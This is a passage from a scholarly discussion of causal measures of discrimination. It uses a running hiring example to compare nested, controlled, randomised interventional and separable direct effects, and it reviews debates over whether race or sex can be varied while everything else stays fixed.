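An analyst can keep the nested measure and accept a range of possible values. In the hiring example, the single-world conditions alone limit the Ctf-DE to between −0.075 and 0.35. We get these limits by applying Robins and colleagues' bounds for yes-or-no variables to each region separately. The lower limit occurs when the people who would have a given qualification under a0 are, as far as possible, those whom the employer would reject under a1. Because this range includes zero, the evidence of direct discrimination from the Ctf-DE depends on cross-world independence, even when there is no hidden common cause that an experiment on A and M could detect.

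Weaker assumptions can also produce a single figure. Andrews and Didelez discuss the assumption that being treated as a1 helps people who would have qualification m under a0 as much, on average, as it would help everyone if they all had qualification m. This assumption gives 0.20 again, but it still involves outcomes in two worlds, so experiments on A and M cannot test it.

Nabi and Benkeser show when a nested effect can be written in terms of single worlds. They suppose that some people have a "susceptibility marker", a pre-existing characteristic that does not depend on A. People who have the marker always have M=1 in a0, and people who lack it never have M=1 in either group. The marker then equals M_{a0}, and we can treat it like any other covariate. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that such markers exist in most settings, and the records in the hiring example rule one out. Such a marker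 would imply that nobody gains the qualification by belonging to a1, but applicants in a1 are 40 percentage points more likely to have it than applicants from the same region in a0.

**Controlled direct effects** give everybody the same qualification. In the hiring example, the employer's preference for a1 is 20 percentage points with either qualification and in both regions. The single-world conditions are enough to compute this preference from the records, so it is evidence of direct discrimination even without cross-world independence. Checking every value of M also reveals opposite biases that a natural direct effect can hide, as in Bhadane and colleagues' example of two university departments. But a controlled effect ignores the qualifications people would actually have, and it has no indirect counterpart.

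An analyst who only wants to know whether a direct effect exists may not need to measure it. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) presents a test that, without assuming cross-world independence, checks whether the mediators account for the whole effect of a treatment. The test assumes that effects along different paths never cancel exactly. This assumption can fail in fairness problems, because a decision-maker who must satisfy demographic parity may make these effects cancel on purpose.

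**Randomised interventional effects** replace a person's own M_{a0} with a random draw from the qualifications that people would have in a0. If we draw from people in the same region, the formula for the Ctf-DE again gives 0.20, and it is correct whether or not cross-world independence holds. But it now answers a different question, about a policy that assigns qualifications by lottery, which Nabi and Benkeser doubt anyone would carry out. Andrews and Didelez add that the direct and indirect parts may not sum to the total effect if A also affects another common cause of M and Y.

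The indirect effect can be positive even when the attribute affects nobody through the mediator. Suppose half the population would acquire the qualification only in group a1, but the employer ignores it when deciding about them. The other half would never acquire it, but would get the job if they had it. Changing a person's group then never changes her job prospects through the qualification, so a court would find nobody whom the practice had harmed in this way. Yet giving everyone a random draw from the qualifications of a1 would give the qualification to half of those who could benefit, raising the hiring rate by 25 percentage points.

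**Separable effects** split the attribute into components that someone could change separately. Robins and colleagues develop the idea from an argument Pearl used to explain natural effects. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other substances in cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. Then people who smoked cigarettes without nicotine would have the nested outcome, the one in which they smoke but have the blood pressure of non-smokers. Removing the nicotine is a single intervention in a single world, and a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could show that the formula is wrong.

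In the river-blindness case, the corresponding experiment would open the clinic to people outside the trial. The effect of willingness on both M and Y would then be visible in the data. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) notes that separable components can also give randomised interventional effects the properties that an indirect effect should have.

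In hiring, one component would be the group that families and schools respond to, and the other would be the group that the employer sees on the application. The altered applications change only the second. This is probably the closest substitute for the Ctf-DE, but it works only if the components are separate, which they are not when a school's name reveals the group. A hidden common cause of M and Y also remains a problem for calculations from records. Nabi and Benkeser consider the approach reasonable in some vaccine trials, where one ingredient produces immunity and another side effects, but more contentious elsewhere.

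### Whether race or sex can change while all else stays fixed

All these measures assume that membership of a1 means the same thing regardless of a person's qualification and region. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects this assumption for race. She argues that anyone who treats race as a separate input, which could vary between otherwise identical people, misunderstands what a racial category is. Most earlier critics had objected instead that nobody can change a person's race.

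On this view, neighbourhood, schooling and contact with the police are part of what gives race its social meaning. Drawing an arrow from race to these variables treats part of what makes up race as an effect of race. The nested term Y_{a1, M_{a0}} then describes a person with the label of one group and the social position of another, and it is unclear what we can learn from how she is treated about discrimination against either group.

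*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) extends the criticism to studies of perceived race. In one example, a prosecutor compares a Black and a white person arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The location is the same, but it makes the Black person seem typical and the white person unexpected, so the comparison changes more than race.

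*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) accepts much of this criticism but keeps the causal model. If a protected attribute is a social construct that shapes other variables, those variables should change with it. In the hiring example, this is a reason to use the total effect among members of a0 (0.36) rather than the Ctf-DE (0.20).

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that critics and defenders have both wrongly assumed that a causal effect must hold all else equal. He compares how one decision-maker would respond to either of two different people. Membership of a racial category depends on actual or presumed descent, so a study can define its members and then either fix their other characteristics or let them vary with race. The same randomised experiment can estimate both effects. When Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on how Hispanic voters judge political candidates,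 he found that they preferred Hispanic candidates when other characteristics varied with ethnicity, but he found no detectable preference when those characteristics stayed the same.

Leavitt shows that the effect Kohler-Hausmann's argument calls for can be defined and estimated, but this does not settle whether it measures discrimination. In the hiring example, if both qualification and region vary as they do among the applicants, the effect is the whole gap of 0.50. That effect would be the same for an employer who hires on qualification alone and one who draws lots that favour a1. An all-else-equal effect would tell these employers apart, so the choice between the measures depends on whether selecting on qualification counts as discrimination.

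The other common reply is to change what the decision-maker perceives, such as the name on an application, rather than the applicant's race. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes this approach and two related ones. One treats race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which researchers can change separately. The other changes signals that reliably indicate a characteristic nobody can change. These approaches make experiments possible, but they measure responses to particular signals, and employers may discriminate in ways that those signals do not trigger.

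Perceived race may also depend on the mediators. *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market* uses records of 330,000 Brazilian workers from 2003 to 2015. In more than a fifth of cases, employers classified a worker's race differently from the worker. Among workers with the same skin tone, university graduates were 10 percentage points more likely to be perceived as White. If education is the mediator, it affects the decision partly by changing which race the employer sees. Some unequal treatment by perceived race will therefore appear in the indirect effect, where an analyst might excuse it as a reward for education.

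One can also defend the model without claiming that anyone could carry out the intervention. Plečko and Bareinboim use structural models to describe the mechanisms that produce a disparity, so do(a1) means replacing an input to those mechanisms. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* reports that Pearl has likewise come to distinguish hypothetical interventions from a notion of causation based on which variables "listen to" others. In response, it raises the questions of whether such a model still makes predictions and how anyone could check them.

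The altered applications provide such a check for the employer's own decision, since they change the group that the employer sees. No comparable experiment exists for the arrow from race or sex to qualification, which summarises years of treatment by many people. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) addresses this problem by treating race as a summary of more detailed features. An analyst then has to state which features make up the category and which are its effects. In the hiring example, counting region as part of group membership would move the 14 percentage points of the spurious effect into the effect of group, even though the data would be the same.
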